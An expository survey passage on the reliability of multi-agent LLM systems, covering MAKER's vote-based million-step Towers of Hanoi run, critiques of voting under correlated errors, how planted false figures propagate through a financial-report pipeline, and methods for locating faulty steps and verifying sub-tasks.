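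Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require several linked facts and gave every arrangement the same limit on thinking tokens. The sequential team in the table has a planner, agents that work through the steps in order, and an agent that merges their results. The figures are accuracies averaged over all models and both question sets.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
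|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, the models hardly reasoned, so we can learn little from the first line. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent beat all five team designs in the study. At 10,000, three of the five had almost caught up, but the sequential team was still clearly behind, as was a team whose agents solved separate sub-tasks in parallel (39.9%). The single agent also tended to use less of its token allowance.

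With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the sequential team correctly answered 72 questions that the single agent got wrong, and the single agent correctly answered 124 that the team got wrong. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. This helped when the single agent had searched too narrowly, but it often led the team away from the question.

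Tran and Kiela made the context harder to use by replacing some of its tokens with random ones. The single agent did better when 30% were replaced, but the sequential team did clearly better at 70%. But when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, which is closer to what happens in a real document, the single agent stayed ahead throughout.

A fair comparison between a team of agents and a single agent requires equal access to information as well as equal tokens. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) discuss an objection from Ao and others (2026) that if a team has more tools or retrieves more text than the single agent, its lead may have nothing to do with how it divides the work. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also cite Xu and others (2026), who report that single agents with the same tools and retrieved text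 often match or beat teams at much lower cost.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tested five arrangements using Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. All five had the same tools and prompt template, and none could search the web. No difference between any two arrangements was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With only 100 questions, the test could have missed a real difference. The arrangements could also use different amounts of computation.

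## MAKER: a million small steps with voting

In Kim and colleagues' tests, teams of agents did worst at crafting, where each action depends on the state the previous one left. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a puzzle made up of 1,048,575 such actions. Their system, MAKER, gave every move to a separate agent, decided each one by a vote among several answers, and finished without a mistake.

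### Why one call fails

The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom, and the player must move the stack to the third peg. The player can move only one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty.

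A model can't write the twenty-disk solution in a single output. Even at one token per move, the solution would be eight times as long as the 128,000 tokens that the 2026 models described earlier can write, and a move such as "[1, 0, 2]" (disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2) takes several tokens. The solution would not fit into a context window either. The largest window in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models on this puzzle and eight others, is 1,048,576 tokens.

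*Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an account by Cognizant, where most of the MAKER team works, reports that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 solved small versions of the puzzle perfectly but failed completely beyond about eight disks, even with enough tokens. The models may still have understood the puzzle well enough. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit algorithm for moving ten disks, and their accuracy fell with the number of moves in the pattern expected from small random errors adding up.

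Even a low error rate can ruin a run of this length. By the pⁿ formula, a model that gets 99.9% of moves right will make its first mistake after about 1,000 moves on average. To have a 95% chance of finishing all 1,048,575 moves, it would need an error rate below one in 20 million.

### One move per agent

Each MAKER agent makes one move. Its prompt contains the rules, the current position of all the disks, the previous move and this strategy:

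- If the previous move did not involve disk 1 (the smallest), move disk 1 one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve disk 1.

With two disks, for example, disk 1 goes to the middle peg, disk 2 goes to the third, and then disk 1 goes on top of disk 2. The strategy works for any even number of disks.

The agent returns its move and the resulting position, which becomes the next agent's input. Nothing else passes between them, so the millionth agent has as short a context as the first. But no agent can discover an earlier mistake. If one omits a disk when copying the position, every later agent will work from the wrong position.

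MAKER therefore has several agents make the same move independently and compares their answers. This duplication is deliberate, although it wastes effort in most pipelines. Two answers count as the same only if they match exactly.

### Voting by a margin of k

MAKER keeps sampling answers until one has k more votes than any other. With k = 3, voting ends after three answers if they are all the same. If the votes go A, A, B, A, A, then A wins after the fifth vote.

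To see how reliable this is, suppose that each vote is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and that all the wrong votes go to a single rival. The sequence A, A, B, A, A has probability p⁴(1 − p) if A is correct. Its mirror image, B, B, A, B, B, makes the rival win and has probability p(1 − p)⁴. The first is (p/(1 − p))³ times as likely as the second. Every race that the correct answer wins has a mirror image that it loses, and the ratio is the same for all of them, because the winner always has exactly k more votes than the loser. So the odds in favour of the correct answer are (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1, and the probability of deciding a step correctly is

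$$P_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

A task of s steps succeeds only if every step does:

$$P_{\text{task}} = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}.$$

The table gives the chance of solving the twenty-disk puzzle without an error.

| Lead required (k) | p = 0.90 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0% | about 0% | 35% |
| 3 | about 0% | 34% | 99.9% |
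| 4 | about 0% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | 14% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Success jumps from almost impossible to almost certain within two or three votes because each extra vote of lead divides the error rate per step by about p/(1 − p). At p = 0.99, that is a factor of 99, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. In general, for a target probability t,

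$$k \approx \frac{\ln s - \ln(-\ln t)}{\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)},$$

which grows with the logarithm of s. For a 95% chance of success at p = 0.99, twenty disks need k = 4. Forty disks, with about a trillion moves, need only k = 7.

Each step also needs few votes when p is high. On average, each vote increases the correct answer's lead by 2p − 1, so a step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. At p = 0.99 and k = 4, that is 4.1 votes, barely more than the minimum of 4. Because k grows in proportion to ln s, the total number of votes grows in proportion to s ln s. The votes on one step can run at the same time, so the running time grows only in proportion to s.

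### What happens when agents take more steps

Now suppose that each agent makes m moves and MAKER votes on whole blocks of moves. A block matches the correct one only if all m moves are right, which happens with probability pᵐ. At p = 0.99, that is 37% for 100 moves and 0.004% for 1,000. The correct block is still the likeliest single answer, since the wrong ones go wrong in many different ways, but MAKER may have to draw a huge number of samples before any answer comes up k times. With c as the cost of generating one step, Meyerson and colleagues estimate the total cost as

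$$C \approx \frac{c\,s\,k}{p^{\,m-1}(2p-1)}.$$

At p = 0.99 and with k unchanged, blocks of 100 moves cost 2.7 times as much as single moves, and blocks of 1,000 moves cost about 23,000 times as much. (Fewer blocks mean fewer decisions, so a slightly smaller k would do, but this saves very little.)

The formula gives a strong reason to avoid very long blocks but only a weak reason to use single moves. By this estimate, ten-move blocks cost only 9% more than single moves. They could even be cheaper if p stayed the same, because the estimate leaves out the prompt, which every call has to read again. The cost of long blocks rises so steeply because the voting compares whole blocks. A system could let agents write several moves and still vote on one move at a time, as a later method does.

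### The run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested a range of models on a random sample of steps. Each model's error rate stayed about the same as they added disks, which the formulas require. Small models without special training in reasoning had error rates close to those of much more expensive models, so the team chose gpt-4.1-mini. The open model gpt-oss-20B was projected to cost less, but its hosting service was less reliable. They set k to 3.

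MAKER also discards suspect answers before they count as votes. In the full run, it rejected any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, including any position in which one of the twenty disks was missing or appeared twice, and drew a replacement for each. If a fraction v of the answers is valid, each vote takes 1/v answers on average. Filtering makes up for the extra answers when it raises p enough to allow a smaller k.

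MAKER solved the entire puzzle without an error. Three rounds of voting settled the vast majority of steps, and the number of undecided steps then fell exponentially. A weaker rule that accepts the first answer to get three votes would also have solved the puzzle.

Meyerson and colleagues count how many of the million steps were undecided after each round, which suggests that they sampled many steps at once from positions known in advance, as they had in the preliminary tests. This would not change the outcome, because the vote got every move right, so each agent would have received the same position if the moves had been made one after another.

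This result comes from only one run. The formula gives a 99.9% chance of success at k = 3 if 99.9% of votes are correct on every step, but some steps were much harder than others.

### Errors that several samples share

Voting works if agents make different mistakes, or make them on different steps. Repeated samples from one model might all fail on the same step. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a standard formula for the loss. If any two votes have correlation ρ, then N votes vary as much as

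$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, nine votes are worth about 3.5, and no number of votes is worth more than five.

In MAKER's preliminary tests, errors looked independent, since two runs of gpt-4.1-mini on the same 10,000 steps never got the same step wrong. The full run was large enough to show that they were not. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of one in 1,000, the first two votes should both have been wrong on about one step in the whole puzzle. The number was much higher when Meyerson and colleagues accepted long answers and used a program to repair bad formatting. Rejecting long or badly formatted answers reduced it, but not to the level that independence would predict.

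The improvement comes from a small number of answers. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 shorter ones. Long answers were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate, and k would have been 3 either way. But they tended to occur on the same steps. In one long answer, the agent treated disk 2 as free to move even though disk 1 was on top of it. It therefore seemed to have three legal moves instead of one, and it repeated itself until it reached the test's 2,048-token limit.

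In MAKER, a badly formatted answer probably had the wrong content too, so drawing a fresh sample was safer than repairing it. Replacing an answer also took very little compute, because each one contained only a single move. This finding is useful for other pipelines, where developers often repair badly formatted answers to avoid generating new ones. I-Design's validator, for example, sends an entry back for correction.

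The filter missed wrong answers at step 10,241, which took 18 rounds to decide, far more than any other step. The third peg held a long stack, listed from the bottom up, with disk 14 first and disk 2 last. In two groups of wrong answers, the model mistook disk 14 for the top of the stack and moved disk 13 onto the peg. Disk 13 was at the start of the list in one group and at the end in the other, so they counted as different answers. Both passed the format check because every disk appeared exactly once.

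The correct answer won, and its lead grew as Meyerson and colleagues drew more samples. The split between the two wrong groups may have helped it win. But a run could easily fail on a step like this. If 60% of votes were correct and the rest went to one rival, requiring a lead of three votes would pick the right answer only 77% of the time.

A few lines of code would have caught both mistakes, since disk 13 can't go on top of disk 2. MAKER has no such external check. The theoretical paper *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents MAKER as an example of combining decomposition with cross-checking. It similarly distinguishes MAKER's votes, which are repeated random samples, from deterministic tests.

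### What the puzzle makes easy

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The prompt supplied the strategy, and the division into steps was obvious. Cognizant itself describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan". Each step has exactly one correct answer, so a program can compare answers character by character. The steps are nearly equal in difficulty, and the correct answer was the most likely one at every step.

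A short program can solve the puzzle, and some of the models that fail to write out the moves can write that program. Meyerson and colleagues call their result a "multi-agent advantage", meaning that a team solved a problem that a single agent can't. This is true only of agents without tools, because a single agent that can run code would need just one call.

They reply that they use the puzzle to test whether a system can keep following instructions over a million steps, not for its solution. It suits this purpose because the correct answer to every step is known. Another objection is that most real tasks can survive a few errors. They answer that some safety-critical tasks can't, and that aiming for zero errors exposes rare faults that a test that allows some errors would hide. The fault at step 10,241 supports this, because an average accuracy score would never have revealed it.

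The researchers supplied the strategy and say they studied only how agents execute a plan, not the insight needed to devise one. They propose extending the method by having agents also vote on how to create each sub-task, and report a promising first trial in which agents divided up multiplication problems themselves. Which important tasks can be split into small enough steps remains an open question. The researchers also suggest that such systems would be safer, because agents that each see one small step are easier to audit and have less opportunity to collude, but the experiment did not test this.

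*Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) takes the objection about programs further and recommends moving every rule-based part of a task into code, leaving the model only the rest. Nine models, ranging from one with 494 million parameters to a leading commercial model, scored identically on the remaining sub-tasks. Stronger models still did better on the one task that did not decompose. For the Towers of Hanoi, this approach would move the whole task into code.

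### A shorter puzzle that voting can't solve

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the method on Checkers Jumping, a less regular puzzle. Two blocks of n coloured pieces face each other on a single row of squares and have to change places by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is 195 for n = 13. As with MAKER, the prompt contained the strategy, each call made one move, and an answer needed a lead of three votes, but Pushkin and Abbé did not discard suspect answers.

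The table shows how often GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in 50 runs.

| Method | n = 13 | n = 14 | n = 15 | n = 16 | n = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move per call, no voting | 0% | 36% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| One move per call, lead of three votes | 20% | 100% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

With voting alone, success went from 100% at 14 pieces a side to 0% at 15, then up to 96% at 16. It depended little on the solution's length and mostly on whether the solution contained a "hard step" that the model got wrong more than half of the time. Most steps had an error rate near zero, but one hard step is enough to stop a run. The smaller model o4-mini also had hard steps from 12 pieces a side, and its success with voting fell from 76% at 11 pieces to 16% at 12 and 0% at 13.

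More votes make the result worse on a hard step where the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the correct one. If the correct answer has a 40% chance and its only rival has 60%, the correct answer wins 23% of the time when voting stops at a lead of three votes, and less than 2% of the time when it stops at a lead of ten.

LEAD adds some context back. At each step, it first draws n independent answers and accepts the move if all n agree. If they don't, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting from the current position and also from the one before it. LEAD takes the current move from each sequence and counts it as a vote. Looking ahead helps because a wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, and the model may then correct its mistake. For o4-mini, the longer answers were slightly less accurate on easy steps and more accurate on the hardest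 ones. LEAD solved the puzzle in 76% of o4-mini's runs at n = 13.

LEAD also draws many more samples per step than simple voting, but that can't explain its success on steps where most samples are wrong. Simple voting did better with Qwen3-235B at n = 14, where it solved every run and LEAD solved 84%. And if a model makes the same mistake every time, the first answers all agree and LEAD accepts the wrong move.

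Pushkin and Abbé present these results as a possible limit of MAKER, but say they don't know how much its filter for suspect answers would have helped. The filter might remove some wrong votes, but it can't detect a wrong answer that is short and well formatted. The hard steps were largely different for each model, so mixing models in the vote could help more. Meyerson and colleagues also suggest this, along with rewording the prompt between samples.

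### Are hard steps common?

Outside puzzles, a model often makes the same mistake repeatedly. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B judge nine times whether work by coding agents met particular criteria. On about 80% of the criteria, the judge was usually right, and voting raised its accuracy to nearly 100%. On the other 20%, a single call was right only 10.5% of the time and most of the nine calls were wrong, so adding votes would not correct the result.

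Voting on complete runs helps even less. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that taking the majority answer from several runs of an agent added at most two percentage points of accuracy, compared with 5 to 17 points on questions that a model answers in one go. It attributes this to early wrong actions, which commit the whole run to a wrong course. This supports MAKER's choice to vote at every step, when a vote can still stop an error from spreading. In the same study, accuracy rose by 6 to 14 points when the system gave an answer only if its runs agreed.

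When votes are strongly correlated, longer reasoning may be a better use of tokens. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares N votes with one agent that thinks N times as long. In its worked example, longer thinking lowers the agent's failure rate from 16% towards 8%. Voting does better than longer thinking at correlations of 0 and 0.2, but worse at 0.5 and 0.8. The curve is invented, so the crossover point means little, but the general argument doesn't depend on it. Adding votes can lower the failure rate only as far as the share of cases in which most samples are wrong.

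### The Six Sigma Agent

The most ambitious claim for using voting in everyday work comes from Lyzr, a company that sells agent software. Its paper, *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), describes a design much like MAKER's but does not cite MAKER. It reports 3.4 errors per million actions in checking invoices, routing customer complaints and analysing contracts. That rate is the target of Six Sigma, a method of quality control in manufacturing.

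A planning agent divides each task into small actions, typically six to eight. Five agents, running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, carry out each action. Their answers can differ in wording, so a program converts them into embeddings and groups answers whose embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.85. "$5M" and "$5,000,000" should end up in the same group. If the largest group has at least 60% of the votes, a model picks the best answer from it. Otherwise, the system adds four agents at a time, up to a total of thirteen.

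In one example, the system compared an invoice for $47,832.15 with a contract and found an overcharge of $234.18. The votes were unanimous on six of its eight actions. On another action, one agent added up a column wrongly and the others outvoted it. Disagreement was also a useful warning, as when a 3-to-2 split over whether a security problem was critical prompted a person to review the case.

These examples are plausible, but their error rates were calculated, not measured. According to an appendix, they "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", assuming that each agent errs 5% of the time and that errors are independent. Patel and colleagues do not say how many tasks they ran. To measure a rate of 3.4 per million, they would have needed at least several hundred thousand actions with known correct answers.

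The calculation is also flawed. The formula gives about 1 error per million for thirteen agents, not 3.4, which is the Six Sigma target. The published voting rule accepts any answer with three votes out of five, and the system adds agents only after a disagreement, so three agents that make the same mistake can win before it adds more. If errors were independent, at least three of the five agents would be wrong in about 1,160 of every million actions. Not all of these would become errors, because the wrong answers might differ.

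Correlation causes a much larger problem. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between errors by different companies' models, compared with about 0.4 for repeated samples from one model. Their own bound on the error rate with correlated votes is

$$P \le (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{ind}} + \rho\,p,$$

where P_ind is the rate for independent errors. With ρ = 0.08 and p = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million. That is still twelve times better than a single agent with an error rate of 5%, but it is more than a thousand times the rate they claim. They conclude that the system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99. By their bound, thirteen agents could tolerate about 0.00005.

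Grouping answers by similarity adds a risk that exact matching avoids. Two invoice totals that differ by one digit can have very similar embeddings, so the program may count a wrong figure as a vote for the right one. A model then judges which answer in the group to use. For invoices, a program could compare the figures exactly and redo the arithmetic, leaving the agents to vote only on questions a program can't answer.

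## A four-agent financial report: how an early error travels

MAKER's agents couldn't notice an earlier mistake, so each vote had to catch errors before the next agent started. Most pipelines don't vote at every step, and their agents rewrite what they receive instead of copying it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted false figures in a pipeline that writes financial reports and tracked them from agent to agent. They also compared checking at every handoff with checking only at the end.

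### From a wrong figure to an approved conclusion

The pipeline has four agents that work in sequence. The researcher extracts figures from a company's filings, the analyst calculates growth rates and ratios, the writer turns the analysis into a report of 300 to 500 words, and the reviewer checks the report for consistency. Each later agent receives only the text from the one before it, so only the researcher can consult the filings.

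Singh and Pawar use Boeing to illustrate the problem. Suppose the researcher agent gives the company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion.

| Agent | What becomes of the error | What a person needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Costs were $71.2 billion | One figure from the filing |
| Analyst | Costs rose 8.3% in a year | Two figures and a calculation |
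| Writer | Costs rose 8.3% to $71.2 billion because of supply chain disruption | The same, plus some knowledge of what drove Boeing's costs |
| Reviewer | The analysis is sound | The same, plus a reason to doubt an approved report |

A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before. If that earlier figure is right, Boeing's actual costs fell by 4%, and the writer has explained a rise that never happened. The explanation is the hardest part to check, because Boeing may well have had supply chain trouble that year. The reviewer has no filing to compare the report with, and the report is internally consistent.

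Singh and Pawar argue that this rewriting destroys the information a later check would need. That would be true if the report kept only the growth rate, but in their example the writer's sentence still includes the $71.2 billion, so anyone with the filing could check it.

### Planting 346 errors

The experiments used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a collection of questions about companies' filings with answers from experts. For each question, a program changed two or three numbers in the researcher's output before the analyst received it, which made 346 errors in all. It raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. (The Boeing error, at 12.8%, would have been slightly too small.)

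In the first experiment, all four agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o then checked each agent's output for suspicious figures, without any source documents. Separately, a program compared the numbers with reference values. The table gives the share of the 346 errors that each check detected.

| Output | GPT-4o judge | Program with reference values | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
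| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the decline came when the analyst and the writer rewrote the material. The reviewer made little difference.

Confident prose can't be the only reason detection fell, because the program only compares numbers and its detection rate fell slightly more than the judge's. The numbers themselves must have changed. Later agents may have rounded them, replaced them with growth rates or left them out. Leaving out a false figure is a good outcome, but it would count here as a missed detection because every rate is a share of all 346 errors. Singh and Pawar say that 23.7% of the errors survived undetected in the final report, but some of those errors may no longer have been in it.

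The judge's 72.0% detection rate at the start may also be too high for natural errors. If the researcher's notes gave the same cost twice and the program changed only one, the contradiction would make the error easier to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in another set of planted errors, a classifier reading one step at a time could pick out the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. Singh and Pawar also don't report how often the judge flagged correct figures, and a judge that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

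Stronger models did better on the researcher's notes. The best of the five tested, Qwen3.5-397B, found 87.0% of the errors, including 98.0% of the false percentages but only 85.6% of the false dollar amounts. A cost figure 20% too high can be plausible for a large company.

### Checks at the handoffs and at the end

For the comparison of checks, the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The check was again a program that compared numbers with reference values, this time allowing a difference of 2%. At a handoff, it marked each false figure and added an instruction for the next agent to use a corrected one. At the end of the pipeline, it could only detect errors.

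| Measure | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether a pipeline verifies at all. The handoff checks clearly removed many errors, but this comparison can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of being able to repair errors. The end check ran after the last agent and had no way to send the report back, so it couldn't have changed any figures. The difference between 60.7% and 58.4% is presumably chance variation between two runs of the same pipeline.

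A fairer test would let the end check return the report for correction. A program with the right reference values might catch most of the surviving errors, because an error appears to count as surviving only if the planted number itself is in the final text. That way of counting would miss a report that dropped the $71.2 billion and kept the 8.3%. Repairing an error at the end would take more work than repairing it at the first handoff. Changing $71.2 billion to $63.1 billion in the finished report leaves a false growth rate and a pointless explanation, while a correction before the analyst starts prevents both.

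Singh and Pawar attribute the lower quality with handoff checks to gaps left in the reports. In 87 of the 266 errors that the checks caught, the false figure disappeared but the next agent did not put in the right one. The size of the quality loss is uncertain, because the scores for the versions with no check and with an end check differ by 0.28 even though neither version altered the reports. That is more than half of the 0.51 difference between the end check and the handoff checks. The score also measures internal consistency without reference to the filings, so a coherent report full of false figures can score well.

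The checks had better reference data than most working pipelines would have. In FinanceBench, experts had already picked out the evidence. A company that automates such reports has the filings, but its program would need to find the right passage for each number. For the first experiment, the reference values also included the researcher's notes from before the program changed them, and no real pipeline has an error-free copy of its own notes.

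It is also unclear how often the checks raise false alarms. Singh and Pawar report that only 1 of 266 interventions rejected a correct value. But 266 is also the number of planted errors that the checks caught, so the figure seems to cover only those errors, not the many correct numbers around them. Spoiling even a few percent of correct outputs can cancel the benefit of a check, as the earlier calculation of compounding errors showed.

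### Testing the escape probabilities

Singh and Pawar describe an error's progress as a Markov process, in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current state. The states are a raw fact, a derived figure, a piece of narrative and an invisible error. At each handoff, the error escapes the check with some probability. Their estimates are 24.6% after the researcher, 48.3% after the analyst and 89.3% after the writer. Multiplying them gives the chance of escaping all three checks:

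$$P = 0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 0.106.$$

By this model, the checks should catch about 89% of the errors between them. They caught 76.9%.

The mistake is in how Singh and Pawar calculated the probabilities. The formula requires the chance that the second check misses an error that the first has already missed. They instead used the share of all 346 errors that the second check did not flag, including those the first had flagged, and did the same for the third. The first check flagged 261 errors, which left 85. All three together flagged 266, so the later checks found only 5 of those 85, whereas the model predicts 48.

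The second check flagged 179 errors, but the first had already flagged at least 174 of them, and the analyst had left them in the text. As with MAKER's repeated samples, the misses were not independent. Each check ran the same program, so each would probably miss a number in a format that the program couldn't match.

The 89.3% is also misleading because most of the planted figures were gone by the time the third check ran, so it couldn't flag them. Singh and Pawar report how many remained at each stage, so we can estimate how many of the remaining figures each check flagged.

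| Check | Flagged, of all 346 | Planted figures still in the text | Flagged, of those still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the researcher | 75.4% | 96.8% | 78% |
| After the analyst | 51.7% | 70.2% | 74% |
| After the writer | 10.7% | 24.6% | 43% |

The last rate is still lower, but by then the program had already missed many of the remaining errors twice. In the first experiment, where no earlier check had removed any errors, a similar program found 65.0% of all the errors in the writer's text. So being in a narrative does not by itself make a false figure nearly impossible to catch.

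Singh and Pawar predicted that 10.6% of errors would survive, measured 16.2%, and attribute the difference to rounding and changes of format. A simpler calculation comes closer to the measured rate. The checks missed 23.1% of the errors, and without checks 60.7% of planted figures lasted to the final report. If the missed errors survived at that same rate, 0.231 × 0.607 ≈ 14.0% of all errors would survive. The remaining two percentage points could be flagged errors that an agent kept anyway.

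Singh and Pawar sensibly advise putting the first check right after the researcher, where it caught nearly everything that the three checks caught together. But the later checks may still have mattered. After the analyst, 70.2% of the planted figures were still in the text, compared with 92.2% in the pipeline without checks. After the writer, the shares were 24.6% and 65.9%, so about half of the final advantage appeared only after a second round of warnings. The writer may have needed that second warning, or it may have acted on corrections that the analyst had passed along. Singh and Pawar did not run the pipeline with only the first check, which would settle this.

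### A chain in which errors shrink

Errors don't always get worse as agents pass them on. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of two or three agents on topics such as photosynthesis and black holes. Each agent received the original prompt and all earlier answers, then wrote an improved answer. In the three-agent chains, a hallucination score based on reference facts and a model's judgement fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Of the claims tracked from one agent to the next, 35.2% were corrected, 21.3% stayed wrong and 7.3% got worse.

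Part of the improvement probably comes from the choice of models. GPT-5.3's average score exactly matches the average for first agents, and Llama 3 70B's exactly matches the average for third agents, so these models evidently held the same positions throughout. When the researchers put GPT-5.3 last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338. That still improves on the roughly 0.42 that GPT-5.3 scored when it went first, but by less.

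The improvement also had a price. Factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because agents deleted correct details along with doubtful ones.

These agents had an easier job than the financial reviewer. They all answered the same question, while each agent in the financial pipeline had a different job and saw only the latest version of the text. A model can also use its training to correct a claim about photosynthesis, but that training is much less likely to help it correct one company's cost of goods sold in a particular year.

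### Finding the step where a run went wrong

When a final report is wrong, a developer needs to know which agent to fix. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can identify that agent. The study collected 693 runs from seven agent systems, averaging 7.6 steps per run, and 443 of them ended in a plausible but wrong answer. For each wrong answer, people identified the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right answer.

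Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, naming the right step in 41.1% of the failed runs. GPT-5 managed 32.7%, and random guessing would have scored 8.7%. Tool-use errors were the hardest, and the five commercial models averaged 11.6% on them. The task is hard for people too, since the annotators initially agreed on the step only 77.9% of the time. Liu and colleagues had removed every run on which four models gave the same verdict, so the scores would be higher on an ordinary mix of runs.

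Their results support checking in small pieces. Average accuracy across three models fell from 29.9% on runs of up to five steps to 11.4% on runs of eleven or more. When models read a run one step at a time and stopped at the first error they flagged, average accuracy rose from 24.3% to 36.6%, although this used nearly three times as many input tokens. Checking step by step did not make them better at judging whether the whole run had failed.

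Singh and Pawar cite AgentHallu as confirmation that early errors cause most later failures. AgentHallu's labels alone can't show that, because the annotators were told to trace every failure to its earliest cause.

Scores for locating a step can also mislead if the responsible steps tend to occur in the same place. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. In most of those failures the agent had given up, and the labels put the fault at the point where it did so. The rule did little better than chance on failures with a decisive step that they could confirm by replaying the run. In AgentHallu, reading one step at a time could have the opposite advantage, since a model that stops at the first suspicious step will tend to name early ones.

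Newer models seem to do better, at least on planted errors. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered real agent runs to include errors such as misreading a tool's result or inventing a premise for a plan. On the English runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the first faulty step 76.2% of the time. But GPT-5.4, the best model at telling altered runs from unaltered ones, was only 72.4% accurate at that task, where guessing would give 50%. On Chinese runs, most models were close to guessing.

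### Checks written along with the plan

A pipeline could avoid much of this investigation by testing each sub-task as it finishes. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system that does this. Its planning agent, which runs on GPT-4.1, divides a task into sub-tasks and specifies the data each must return. It also writes checks for each sub-task, as Python code or as instructions for a model. Agents running on the smaller GPT-4o-mini then do the sub-tasks. If an output fails any check, the agent receives the reason and tries again, with up to three attempts in all. If the output still fails, the planner writes a new plan, for up to five rounds.

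The table compares VeriMAP's accuracy with that of a single agent and two similar teams. One team has no checks, and in the other a model checks each output against the sub-task's instructions.

| Task | GPT-4.1 alone | Team, no checks | Team, general check | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about news articles | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| Short programs | 90.2% | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
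| Harder programs | 36.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| School mathematics | 91.8% | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

The checks help the team a great deal, which agrees with Singh and Pawar's results. The gains over a single agent on the stronger model are much smaller, and there are practically none on olympiad problems. Much of VeriMAP's success comes from repair. If it can't make a new plan after a failure, its olympiad score drops from 41.2% to 32.0%, well below the single agent's. Singh and Pawar's pipeline had no chance to repair anything after its end check.

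One olympiad problem shows what a check needs to have in front of it. The task is to find a value of x that never solves the equation

$$(1+a)x^4 + x^3 - (3a+2)x^2 - 4a = 0,$$

whatever the value of a. Both checked teams solved for a and saw that the denominator is zero at x = 2 and x = −2. But at x = −2 the numerator is zero too, so −2 solves the equation for every a, and only 2 is correct. The general check had just the previous step's output to go on and accepted both values. VeriMAP's plan also passed the original equation to the final step, where a Python check rejected −2 and the agent corrected its answer. The financial reviewer was in the same position as the general check, with its predecessor's text and nothing earlier to compare it with.

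VeriMAP's checks still let many errors through. Its final answer was wrong on 58.8% of the olympiad problems, and on 55.4% of all the olympiad problems the answer was wrong but had passed the checks. On the harder programs, 59.5% of the answers were wrong, but only 23.0% were wrong and had passed. With the general check, every wrong program passed. The stricter checks on programs also rejected correct work in 21.6% of the tasks.

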